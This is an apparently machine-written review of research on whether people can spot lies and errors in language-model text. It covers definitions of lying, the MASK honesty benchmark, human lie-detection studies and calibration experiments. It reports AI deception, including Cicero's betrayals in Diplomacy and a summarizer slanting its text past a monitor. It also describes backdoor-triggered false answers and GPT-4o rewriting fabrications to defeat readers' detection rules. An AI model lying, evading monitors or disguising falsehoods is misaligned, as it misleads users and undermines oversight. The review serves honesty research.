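# Whether people can tell when a language model is lying from its text alone

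## What it means for a language model to lie, and how detection is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which words are likely to come next and picking one of the likelier ones. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, then train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant would. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Someone who suspects another person of lying can watch that person's demeanor (how they speak and behave) and consider what they know of the person's past, but someone reading a model's answer has only the text. The reader must rely on cues such as the amount of detail or a doubtful tone, which help only to the extent that they correlate with truth or honesty.

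Experiments can test whether readers recognize when a model is lying, but their results are hard to compare without clear definitions of a lie and of successful detection.

### Lies, errors, fabrications and deception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it to be true. By this definition, a lie can be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He lied because he believed this was false, even though the comrade turns out to be there. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

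The words "believes" and "intention" are hard to apply to a language model, so the definitions here use weaker wording, which avoids some of the difficulty. A *lie* is a statement that the speaker represents as false but presents as true so that someone will believe it. "Represents as false" can mean only that the model consistently gives a contrary answer when asked neutrally. An *error* is a false statement that the speaker does not represent as false. A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is invented content presented as fact, whether or not the model represents it as false. *Deception* is broader than lying and includes any attempt, successful or not, to cause a false belief in order to reach some goal, even by making true statements.

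If a user asks for sources and the model cites a journal article that does not exist, with authors and a year, the citation is a fabrication regardless of its cause. It is also a lie only if the model represents the article as nonexistent, for instance by consistently denying in a fresh conversation that it exists. Otherwise, it is an error. Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Seana Shiffrin, for example, holds that a speaker who is agnostic about a claim but asserts it without qualification is lying, so many invented citations might count as lies under her definition.

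In a second case, an experimenter instructs a model to argue that Sydney is the capital of Australia, though the same model answers "Canberra" without that instruction. The statement is a lie because it is false, the model represents it as false in the sense just given, and the text presents it to the reader as true, even though the motive is the experimenter's. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, offer some evidence that models keep track of the falsehood in such cases. They had three models rate their own answers for how likely they were to be correct and how firmly the model could defend them if challenged. When the models were told to answer falsely instead of normally, ratings of correctness fell further than ratings of defensibility. In one set of scenarios, one model's rating of correctness fell by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The low ratings persisted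 when the same model judged the finished answer in a new conversation, without the instruction.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise an objection to calling this lying. They point out that researchers often get models to deceive by placing them in a fictional scenario, where a model may be playing a deceptive character without aiming to mislead anyone. They think it unclear whether this counts as deception. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently answers as the default assistant, even if the model is speaking as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing took place on a film set. They concede that such statements are not clear examples of deception, but count them because the user sees the same incorrect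 content either way. That seems the right reason to count them in a study of readers.

A bluff in a game can be a lie only if the player makes it in words. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a poker program, Pluribus, that bluffed human players into folding. Pluribus deceived them without lying, because a bet is not a statement. In Werewolf, a party game in which one player has a secret hostile role, the bluff is a sentence such as "I am a villager", which fits the definition of a lie. Some philosophers would exempt it because Werewolf players expect false claims. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan hold that a speaker asserts nothing, and so cannot lie, if the speaker thinks the hearer has no good reason to take the words as sincere. The exemption may matter for blame, but the other players still have to work out which of them is the werewolf.

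The fourth case contains no falsehood. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. The training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any open mention of nationality, and the model came to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. Every sentence in such a summary could be accurate and the summary could still mislead. If the slant serves a goal, the summary is deceptive but not a lie. Philosophers call a truthful statement meant to mislead a *palter*. Checking each sentence of a palter would reveal nothing false, so some researchers study its effect on the listener instead. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure called belief misalignment, which tracked human judgments of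 deception more closely than four earlier measures did.

### Whether a model can believe or intend anything

These verdicts depend on what a model represents and what it aims at, and some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that it represents or aims at anything. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that the basic function of a language model is to generate statistically likely continuations of a text, and that knowing "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowing a fact about anything. The paper argues that building the model into a chat system doesn't change this, because the system does not inhabit the world its users share and so cannot take full part in their practice of telling and checking truths.

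Other skeptics start from Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of *bullshit*, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, but a student padding out an essay on an unread book does not, and these philosophers think a chatbot resembles the student. They argue that a chatbot either has no intentions, and so none to convey truths, or has intentions that its design directs at producing text that passes for human writing. Either way it is indifferent to truth, so its false sentences are not lies. The philosophers also reject the term "hallucinations", because the same process produces the true sentences. They suggest more tentatively that a chatbot may mislead people about what it is doing by appearing to be a speaker with beliefs. The argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth depends largely on next-word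 prediction fully explaining a model's answers. It is less persuasive for models that developers later trained for honesty, though such training does not refute it.

Park and colleagues try to avoid the dispute. They define deception as systematically leading others to believe false things in the service of some end other than truth. They say explicitly that a system can meet this definition without literally having beliefs or goals, as long as it regularly produces false beliefs in its audience and some outcome other than truth explains the pattern. Their leading example is Cicero, a program that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues answer the objection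 that a model merely plays roles by saying that a system that learns to adopt deceptive roles is still a hazard.

The drawback of a behavioral definition is its breadth. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a model repeats a popular misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, because it was trained to imitate human text. But the model may not represent the claim as false, in which case repeating it is an error under the definitions given earlier. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) goes further and classifies hallucinations as "non-strategic" deception, though it allows that "incidental falsehoods" might be the better name.

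Smith and colleagues, by contrast, borrow a scale of deception from animal research and focus only on its highest level. At the lowest level, a stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything. Higher up, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and at the top, a poker player acts because of what an opponent will think. Researchers can tell these levels apart by varying the circumstances. For example, a dog that whines at the door in order to play in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, that is probably all it has learned. Researchers can test a model in the same way, but a single transcript will rarely be enough to show which level of deception is involved.

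A more practical approach checks whether two answers from the same model contradict each other. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 test items around propositions with a known answer, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4 percent. For each item, they gave the model a pressure prompt, a realistic task such as writing a press statement in which a false claim would be convenient. Separately, they asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Another language model then identified the value each reply implied for the proposition. An item counted as a lie if the statement under pressure contradicted a consistent neutral answer. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, the benchmark treated the model as having no belief to lie about. Evasive replies did not count as lies either.

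The design measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its neutral answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or lie despite being well informed. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among ten leading models of early 2025, Ren and colleagues reported lying rates from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced these.

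The MASK benchmark has limits that affect what we can conclude about readers. It covers only explicit false statements, so it would not count the slanted loan summary as a lie. Ren and colleagues wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check whether the model had it. Smith and colleagues cite one MASK item as an example of their concern about role-play. They also found that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, in which case a contradiction between two contexts is not a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude such prompts, including those that cite "new evidence". When they later asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether it had lied, its answer matched their label in 84 percent of cases, which supports their labels.

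All this assumes that a neutral answer reveals something stable. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested that assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in recorded games, and predicting the results of social science experiments. From some of the replies they inferred the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used it to predict the remaining replies. That number accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation for the most capable models, but it predicted the replies of weaker models much less well. Even a skeptic about machine minds can therefore accept "belief" as a useful description of strong models, at least in the thin sense that it predicts what they will do.

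A gap between a model's neutral and pressured answers fits indifference to the truth about as well as it fits an aim to deceive, because a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense may know the truth and not care. The gap can also be missing where one would expect it. Asad and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever an irrelevant trigger appeared, such as a female name. Some of these models rated their false answers as likely to be correct. By the definition of lying used here, those answers are errors, even though researchers trained the models to give them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the temptation to weaken the definition of lying until AI systems can satisfy it. Writing "represents as false" instead of "believes" does weaken the definition slightly, but it gives experimenters a distinction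 between lies and errors that they can check.

### Three things a reader might detect

A reader can ask whether a machine wrote a text, whether the text is false, and whether the speaker is being dishonest. The answers vary independently. A model can write a faithful account of a real event, an honest speaker can be mistaken, and Sartre's prisoner told the truth by accident while trying to deceive his captors. Finding a false statement therefore doesn't show that the speaker lied, and readers can easily mistake error for deceit, or deceit for error. Readers may also form an *impression of sincerity*, a feeling that the speaker means what it says and is being candid with them. This feeling can be strong even when all three judgments are wrong.

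Research on fake news has often merged the first two questions by asking people to sort items into "real" and "fake". Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, object that this method wrongly counts a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation. Their participants rated news fragments on two sliders from 0 to 100, one for whether a human or a machine wrote the fragment and one for whether it was legitimate or fake. The study collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people on fragments from six language models and some human sources. Authorship ratings did not differ significantly between human and machine text (a standardized difference of 0.04), and the average for every model lay between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is the midpoint.

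This evidence is weaker than the paper's flat "they cannot" suggests. About 98 percent of the fragments came from machines, and a nonsignificant result with so few human fragments for comparison does not establish that people are unable to tell. The models were also old, the most recent being GPT-4o. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier and smaller analysis from the same platform, found that GPT-4's text seemed much more human than other models' text, but the larger sample did not confirm this. More important here, the larger study gives no overall figure for how well the legitimacy ratings separated true stories from false ones. Neither slider addresses the third question, because a rating of "fake" does not distinguish an author who lied from one who was mistaken.

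### Measuring detection

The obvious score for a reader is accuracy, the share of judgments that are right. It can mislead badly. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are false. That share, 20 percent, is the *base rate* of falsehood. A reader flags 30 percent of the false answers and 20 percent of the true ones:

| | Reader flags it | Reader believes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 6 | 14 | 20 |
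| True answers | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| All answers | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The reader is right about 6 false answers and 64 true ones, for an accuracy of 70 percent. Someone who believed every answer would score 80 percent. Of the 22 answers the reader flagged, 16 are true, so nearly three in four flags are wrong.

Even so, the reader has picked up something, because false answers draw flags more often than true ones do. *Discrimination* is the name for this: how well a reader's judgments separate true from false, or honest from dishonest, apart from any general tendency to believe. One common measure of it is d-prime, which converts the two flagging rates into positions on a standard bell curve and takes the difference:

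d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.20) = −0.52 − (−0.84) ≈ 0.32

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. A d′ of zero means that readers can't tell false answers from true ones. A reader who flagged 84 percent of false answers and 16 percent of true ones would have a d′ of about 2, so 0.32 indicates only a weak ability to tell them apart.

Another measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher credibility rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The reader in the example has an AUC of 0.55, calculated from flags alone. If the reader had given graded ratings that followed bell curves with the same d′, the AUC would be about 0.59.

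Unlike accuracy, neither measure depends on the base rate. If the same reader judges 50 false answers and 50 true ones, and flags each kind at the same rate as before, accuracy drops to 55 percent, which now beats the 50 percent from believing every answer. The share of flags that are correct rises from 27 to 60 percent, even though the reader is no better at telling false answers from true ones.

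*Truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are, also depends on the share of answers that are true. The reader shows a large truth bias in the balanced set, believing 75 answers when only 50 are true, but none in the original set, where the reader believed 78 and 80 were true. Experimenters who make half their items false will therefore tend to find more truth bias than readers would show with a model that is usually right.

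A change in general suspicion can also be mistaken for a change in skill. If the reader in the original example grew warier and flagged 60 percent of the false answers, a d′ of 0.32 implies that the reader would also flag about 47 percent of the true ones, and accuracy would fall to 54 percent. Loth and colleagues found something like this difference between people. Their participants included "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones, and neither habit involves telling items apart.

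Many experiments measure how far readers' opinions move after a language model argues for a claim, without asking them to flag anything. They treat movement toward a false claim as a failure to detect it. This is indirect evidence, because a reader may suspect the model of arguing in bad faith and still find one of its points convincing, while a reader with a firm prior opinion may not move despite noticing nothing wrong with the argument. Easily persuaded readers will also move toward true and false claims alike, so movement toward false claims reflects both how well readers tell true claims from false ones and how readily they agree in general. A more informative measure is the *truth advantage*, which is how much more often true claims persuade readers than false ones argued by the same kind of speaker. If a model persuades 40 percent of readers when it argues for true claims and 37 percent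 when it argues for false ones, the truth advantage is 3 percentage points. That would suggest that the truth of a claim made little difference to whether readers accepted it, but it wouldn't show how many of them thought the model was lying.

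## How well people judge other people's honesty

Psychologists have long measured how well people can tell lies from truths. In a typical experiment, researchers tell students to lie or tell the truth about, for instance, their opinions or something they have witnessed. Other people then watch recordings and decide which statements were lies. Because the liars know that what they say is false, these experiments test whether people can recognize lies and not just errors. Their results are the natural benchmark for how well readers can detect lies in a model's text.

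### Slightly better than a coin toss

The standard summary is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that statistically pools results from 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. The judges did not know the speakers and had no special equipment or training for the task. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements lasting about a minute. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The judges averaged 54 percent.

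Judges recognized 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, because they leaned toward believing what they heard. They were also poor at telling truths from lies on measures that set this truth bias aside, with an average d′ of 0.24. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57, lower than that of the imaginary reader in the previous section.

Average accuracy also varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points once Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance differences between groups of judges. People whose work involves judging credibility did no better than students. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, so studies differed mostly in how suspicious their judges were.

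The meta-analysis compared how accurately people judged honesty from video, sound and transcripts. Judges who saw silent video were less accurate than those who read a transcript or heard the speaker, with or without a picture. Across all the studies, accuracy was 50.5 percent for silent video, 53 percent for sound alone and 54 percent for sound with picture. In experiments that compared them directly, accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound alone and sound with picture. Few experiments used transcripts (only ten comparisons set them against silent video), so they could have missed a modest advantage or disadvantage for readers. Still, there is little sign that people lose much accuracy by not seeing a speaker's face. In a handful of comparisons, readers of transcripts were also somewhat more suspicious than people who could both see and hear the speaker.

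### Weak cues

People may score poorly because liars hardly behave differently from anyone else. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. Many of the cues had only a weak link to lying or no discernible one. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense than truth tellers, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. The links were stronger when speakers were motivated to succeed, particularly when their identity was at stake and not just money.

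*The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a median difference between liars and truth tellers of 0.10 standard deviations across 88 behavioral cues. At that difference, the two groups overlap by 96 percent. A judge who relied on a single cue of that strength would rate a random truth as more honest than a random lie about 53 percent of the time.

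Even these figures may be too generous. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that publication bias and small studies have greatly inflated many published effects. A small study of a weak cue reaches statistical significance only if it overestimates the cue's strength. If journals prefer significant results, later reviewers find and average these overestimates.

### The lens model

People might fail to detect lies because the cues are weak, or because they look for the wrong ones, such as shifty eyes. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* lets researchers separate these two explanations. It treats cues as a lens through which a judge sees something not directly visible, here whether the speaker is lying.

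The analysis starts with a set of cues measured for many statements. Researchers first find the weighted combination of cues that best predicts which statements are lies. The correlation between those predictions and the truth shows how much information the cues contain. They then find the combination of the same cues that best predicts the judge's verdicts. That correlation shows how consistently the judge relies on the cues. Finally, they correlate the two sets of predictions with each other, which shows how well the judge's weighting matches the valid one. If whatever the two formulas miss is unrelated, the judge's accuracy, expressed as a correlation between verdicts and truth, is the product of the three:

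accuracy = information in the cues × consistency × match

Suppose the values are 0.3 for how informative the cues are, and 0.7 and 0.9 for how well the judge uses them. Accuracy is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.19. It would rise only to 0.3 if the judge became perfectly consistent and weighted every cue correctly, but to 0.38 if the cues became twice as informative and the judge did not improve.

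Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, estimated the real values from four meta-analyses:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

By this estimate, a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. Accuracy is limited mainly by the low figure of 0.36; the corresponding figure averaged 0.80 in 249 lens-model studies of other kinds of judgment. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and fail mainly because the signs of lying are so weak.

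The figure of 0.93 is less certain than the others. No study had measured the match directly, so Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing the known accuracy by the other two values. This assumes that the two formulas' errors are unrelated. If the errors are as closely related as they usually are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Mistaken weighting would then matter more, but weak cues would still be the larger problem.

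Part of the confusion about false beliefs comes from asking people what they look for. In a survey of 58 countries, averted eyes were the most common answer in 51. Levine (2018) likewise notes that belief in such signs crosses cultures, religions and languages. Yet eye contact has only a weak relation to the verdicts people actually give. Hartwig and Bond's figures for six cues show what matters more. A negative number means that people who show more of the cue lie less, or that others suspect them less:

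| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Pleasant face | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Judges are right about which way detail, plausibility and uncertainty relate to lying, but they give each cue more weight than its link with lying warrants. How competent a speaker seemed was among the cues most strongly related to people's verdicts, but it had almost no relation to honesty. That last result rests on only 90 speakers. If readers judge text the same way, they will trust a model more when it sounds competent, whether or not it is being honest.

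### Looking honest, and the presumption of honesty

Some people come across as sincere and others as evasive, whether or not they are lying. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues that this difference in demeanor influences judgments of honesty more than anything else does. Like a pleasant face or an air of competence, demeanor belongs to the speaker more than to any particular statement.

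Suppose judges believe sincere-looking speakers 80 percent of the time and evasive-looking ones 30 percent of the time, regardless of what they say. If everyone lies half the time, the judges are right in half of cases. If an experimenter records only sincere-looking truth tellers and evasive-looking liars, in equal numbers, accuracy rises to 75 percent. If the experimenter instead records equal numbers of sincere-looking liars and evasive-looking truth tellers, it falls to 25 percent. The judges are equally bad at detecting lies in all three experiments, and they would agree with one another about whom to trust.

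Fear of being disbelieved can also make a person look dishonest. Bond and DePaulo suggest that this happens because people picture liars as tormented and guilty, and anyone anxious to be believed begins to look that way. In silent video, judges believed 54 percent of speakers who had no special reason to be convincing, but only 47 percent of those who did. Motivation did not significantly affect whether speakers sounded truthful. American courts nevertheless instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanor.

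Levine's wider *truth-default theory* explains why judges lean toward belief. According to the theory, people normally assume that what they hear is honest, either because they do not consider that it might be deceptive or because they have too little evidence of deceit to change their minds. The theory describes this habit as sensible because most people tell the truth most of the time. If nine statements in ten are true, a judge who matches Bond and DePaulo's averages, recognizing 61 percent of truths and 47 percent of lies, is right in only about one in eight accusations of lying.

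Levine also proposes that people do slightly better than guessing because a few liars are transparent, rather than because people have a slight ability to detect lies from anyone. The averages are at least consistent with that. If one lie in seven were obvious to everybody, and judges treated the rest exactly as they treat truths, they would catch 47 percent of lies.

According to the Adaptive Lie Detector account, a rival theory, people have no default assumption about whether others are honest. In this theory, they rely on clues in the statement when these are informative and otherwise on how common lying is in the situation. They would then usually believe others because others are usually honest. The two theories should make different predictions when people know that lies are common.

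*Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this, using text alone. Participants read one short statement about someone's weekend plans, knowing that half of the statements were lies, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. Those who had no help from an algorithm called only 19 percent of the statements lies and were right 46 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The low accusation rate seems to suggest that people believe statements by default. But participants also knew that each accusation would cost the writer £2, so some may have suspected a lie and decided not to punish it.

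Von Schenk and colleagues trained a program on labeled statements of the same kind, and it classified 67 percent of new ones correctly. The texts therefore contained information that readers did not use, which fits poorly with the idea that people already weight the available cues almost perfectly. The comparison is a little unfair to the readers, because the program had learned from more than a thousand labeled examples, while people rarely find out whether a stranger has lied to them.

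### Questions, evidence and content

The main challenge to these pessimistic findings is that people mostly just watch in the experiments. Outside the laboratory, according to truth-default theory, people usually discover lies because the liar confesses or because they know something that contradicts the story. For example, an interviewer who has a receipt from a shop can ask a suspect where they went that afternoon before mentioning the receipt. An innocent customer has little reason to leave out the shop, but a guilty one may do so, and the interviewer can then catch the contradiction without reading the suspect's face.

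Talking with a speaker does not seem to be enough to make people good at judging honesty. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people who talked with the speaker did not do significantly better than outside observers. In *To Tell The Truth*, Hazra and Majumder (2023) studied a more demanding case, 150 rounds of an American television game show from the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and four judges questioned them after hearing a sworn statement of facts about the real one. The judges picked the right contestant 41 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. The real contestant had to answer truthfully but shared in the prize money for wrong votes, so had no wish to be recognized. A system built on GPT-4, which among other things checked each answer against the sworn statement, achieved similar accuracy from transcripts alone.

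Questions help more when they make truthful and deceptive answers differ. Hartwig and Bond likewise conclude from the lens model that it is easier to improve detection by increasing the differences between liars and truth tellers than by teaching judges which cues are valid. One way to do this is to ask for more detail, which someone who was there can usually supply but someone inventing a story may struggle to provide.

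Verschuere and colleagues proposed judging a statement's honesty only by how detailed it is. In two of their nine studies, 338 people rated written alibis, some true and some invented. One group judged honesty however they liked, a second rated only the amount of detail, and a third rated only whether the details could be checked. The researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi, found the cutoff that best separated truths from lies in one study, and applied it to the other. The first group's judgments classified 50 to 52 percent of the alibis correctly, compared with 65 to 67 percent for ratings of detail and 69 to 70 percent for ratings of checkability.

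A single reader is unlikely to do as well on the same alibis, because averaging cancels out many individual mistakes. People who considered only detail were right 59 percent of the time in one later study and 66 percent in another, compared with 54 and 59 percent for people who weighed four cues, including detail. Interviewers who applied the detail-only rule on the spot to 44 people judged 79 percent of them correctly, but that study had no comparison group. The benefit depended on choosing a good cue, as a rule based on averted eyes was far worse at separating truths from lies.

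Hartwig and Bond found that people already respond to detail, so the rule may help by stopping them from also responding to things like apparent competence. It may also have helped because these statements suited it. DePaulo and colleagues' average figure for detail implies an AUC of about 0.61, but ratings of detail in the alibi studies reached 0.71 and 0.72. The original studies used interviewing techniques that draw out detail, which would have widened the gap in detail between people who had something to remember and those who did not.

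### When a language model rewrites the lie

A rule that treats a lack of detail as a sign of lying can be beaten by anyone who can easily add detail. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested this with 243 true stories from people's lives and 262 fabricated ones. The writers of the fabricated stories received a short summary of someone else's experience and described it as their own.

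Readers who judged the original stories freely could not tell the true ones from the fabricated ones, with an AUC of 0.51. Those who rated only detail did slightly better, at 0.58, but well below the result for the same rule with alibis. Kleinberg and colleagues then told GPT-4o that readers would take detail as a sign of truth and had it rewrite each fabricated story at a similar length, leaving the true stories unchanged. A new group of readers, all using the detail rule, gave the two kinds of story almost identical ratings, and the AUC fell to 0.50.

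The rewriting therefore removed a small advantage that only readers with the rule had. In lens-model terms, it reduced the validity of their one cue to about zero, so applying the cue carefully could not help. An earlier round of the experiment suggests that ordinary readers can do worse than chance. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the fabrications with only the instruction to make them seem truthful, readers judging freely found them more truthful than the real stories (an AUC of 0.43).

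GPT-4o defeated the detail rule completely only when its rewriting targeted what readers were looking for. When it instead tailored the fabrications to fool a word-counting program, readers using the rule still reached an AUC of 0.61. Kleinberg and colleagues had not warned readers that a machine might have rewritten some of the stories, and a warning might have helped. People invented the lies and GPT-4o only rewrote them, so the experiment does not show whether lies that a model composes itself have distinctive features. After the rewriting that defeated human readers, the word-counting program still classified 63 percent of the stories correctly, compared with 64 percent of the originals.

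## Telling correct answers from wrong ones

The people who wrote those stories knew which of them were false. A language model can also give a wrong answer without aiming to mislead. Readers who know the subject may recognize the mistake, but others need some sign of it in the text, and there may be none because the answer involves no deception. However, models can partly predict which of their own answers are wrong, and their wording might reflect this.

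### What an ordinary answer conveys

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from a model's explanation whether its answer is correct. They put multiple-choice exam questions to two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o. For the exam questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer relative to the other options. For the trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They also had the models explain their answers in the usual way. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. These participants did not see the model's confidence, and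 most had no special knowledge of the subjects.

Steyvers and colleagues compared the readers with the models in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely ratings match the real success rate. If a reader gives a group of answers a 90 percent chance of being correct and only 60 percent of them are, the ratings are 30 points too high. To get a single figure, the researchers sorted the ratings into bands, found the gap between the average rating and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more ratings:

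calibration error = Σ (ratings in band ÷ all ratings) × |average rating in band − share correct in band|

The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between their AUCs. A reader can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 55 percent of a model's answers are correct, someone who rates every answer at 55 percent has no calibration error but an AUC of only 0.5.

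| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only a little better than guessing. Their scores are close to the 0.57 that Bond and DePaulo's averages imply for people judging other people's lies, although the tasks are very different. The models' confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones much better than the readers did, though still far from perfectly.

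The readers were also badly calibrated, mostly because they rated the answers too highly. Their calibration error was about 29 percentage points for GPT-3.5. This may overstate the error in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People used to a model that is usually right would overrate it on such a set. The low AUCs are harder to explain this way, because truth bias does not affect them.

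In a second set of experiments, with another 179 people, each answer came in one of nine versions, which combined three levels of expressed confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. The long explanations typically had about 60 to 115 words and the short ones about 25 to 35. The briefest versions had about nine words and gave the answer and the statement of confidence without any reasoning.

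Readers gave higher ratings to longer explanations, but these did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both figures are low partly because readers believed the statements of confidence, which the researchers had assigned without regard to the model's actual confidence. Readers still did at least as well without an explanation, which suggests that what little ability they had came mainly from their own knowledge of the question.

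Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers whose wording already did, such as "I am not sure" for an answer in which the model had little confidence. Both gaps shrank clearly for all three models, though readers generally remained less well calibrated than the models. In lens-model terms, matching increased the validity of a cue that readers already relied on. The result is a simulation, because no reader saw a full set of matched answers. Readers who did might learn to trust the wording more and improve further.

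People who can tell that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they picked the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right in 39 percent of those cases. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their choices.

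Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why models do not express their doubts. Training may favor text that is more convincing than it should be, because developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

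### Fabrications, subtle and obvious

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions, one genuine, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. For a question about the Sun's color when seen from space, the genuine answer was that it appears white, the minor fabrication was that it "surprisingly" takes on a pale violet hue, and the major fabrication was that it is a brilliant neon green that space agencies have kept secret. Each of 419 participants read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

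Readers rated genuine answers above minor fabrications, and minor fabrications above major ones. Without any warning, the average ratings were 3.98, 3.29 and 2.56, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. But by Nahar and colleagues' count, readers detected only 25 percent of minor fabrications and 48 percent of major ones, which the researchers describe as performance at or below chance.

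That description is too harsh, because a low detection rate may reflect truth bias rather than poor discrimination, and guessing on a five-point scale with a neutral middle would not obviously produce a 50 percent rate. The ratings show that readers could tell the three kinds of answer apart to some extent. They often seem to have found a fabrication less convincing than a genuine answer but not called it false. This is a strong truth bias, since two-thirds of the answers they read were fabrications.

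The fabrications may also have been easier to notice than ordinary mistakes, because a model is unlikely to use words such as "surprisingly" or mention closely guarded secrets when it is simply wrong. The same model had given the correct answer when asked plainly, so these false answers are closer to lies than to errors under the definitions used here. Participants, however, had to judge only whether the answers were accurate.

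### Help that stays within the text

About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The warning lowered the average rating of minor fabrications from 3.29 to 3.13 and that of major ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Ratings of genuine answers stayed the same, so the warning seems to have helped people tell fabrications from genuine answers slightly better, rather than just making them more suspicious of every answer. Perhaps it prompted them to compare the answers with what they already knew. But participants who saw the warning were just as willing to "like" or share fabrications as those who didn't.

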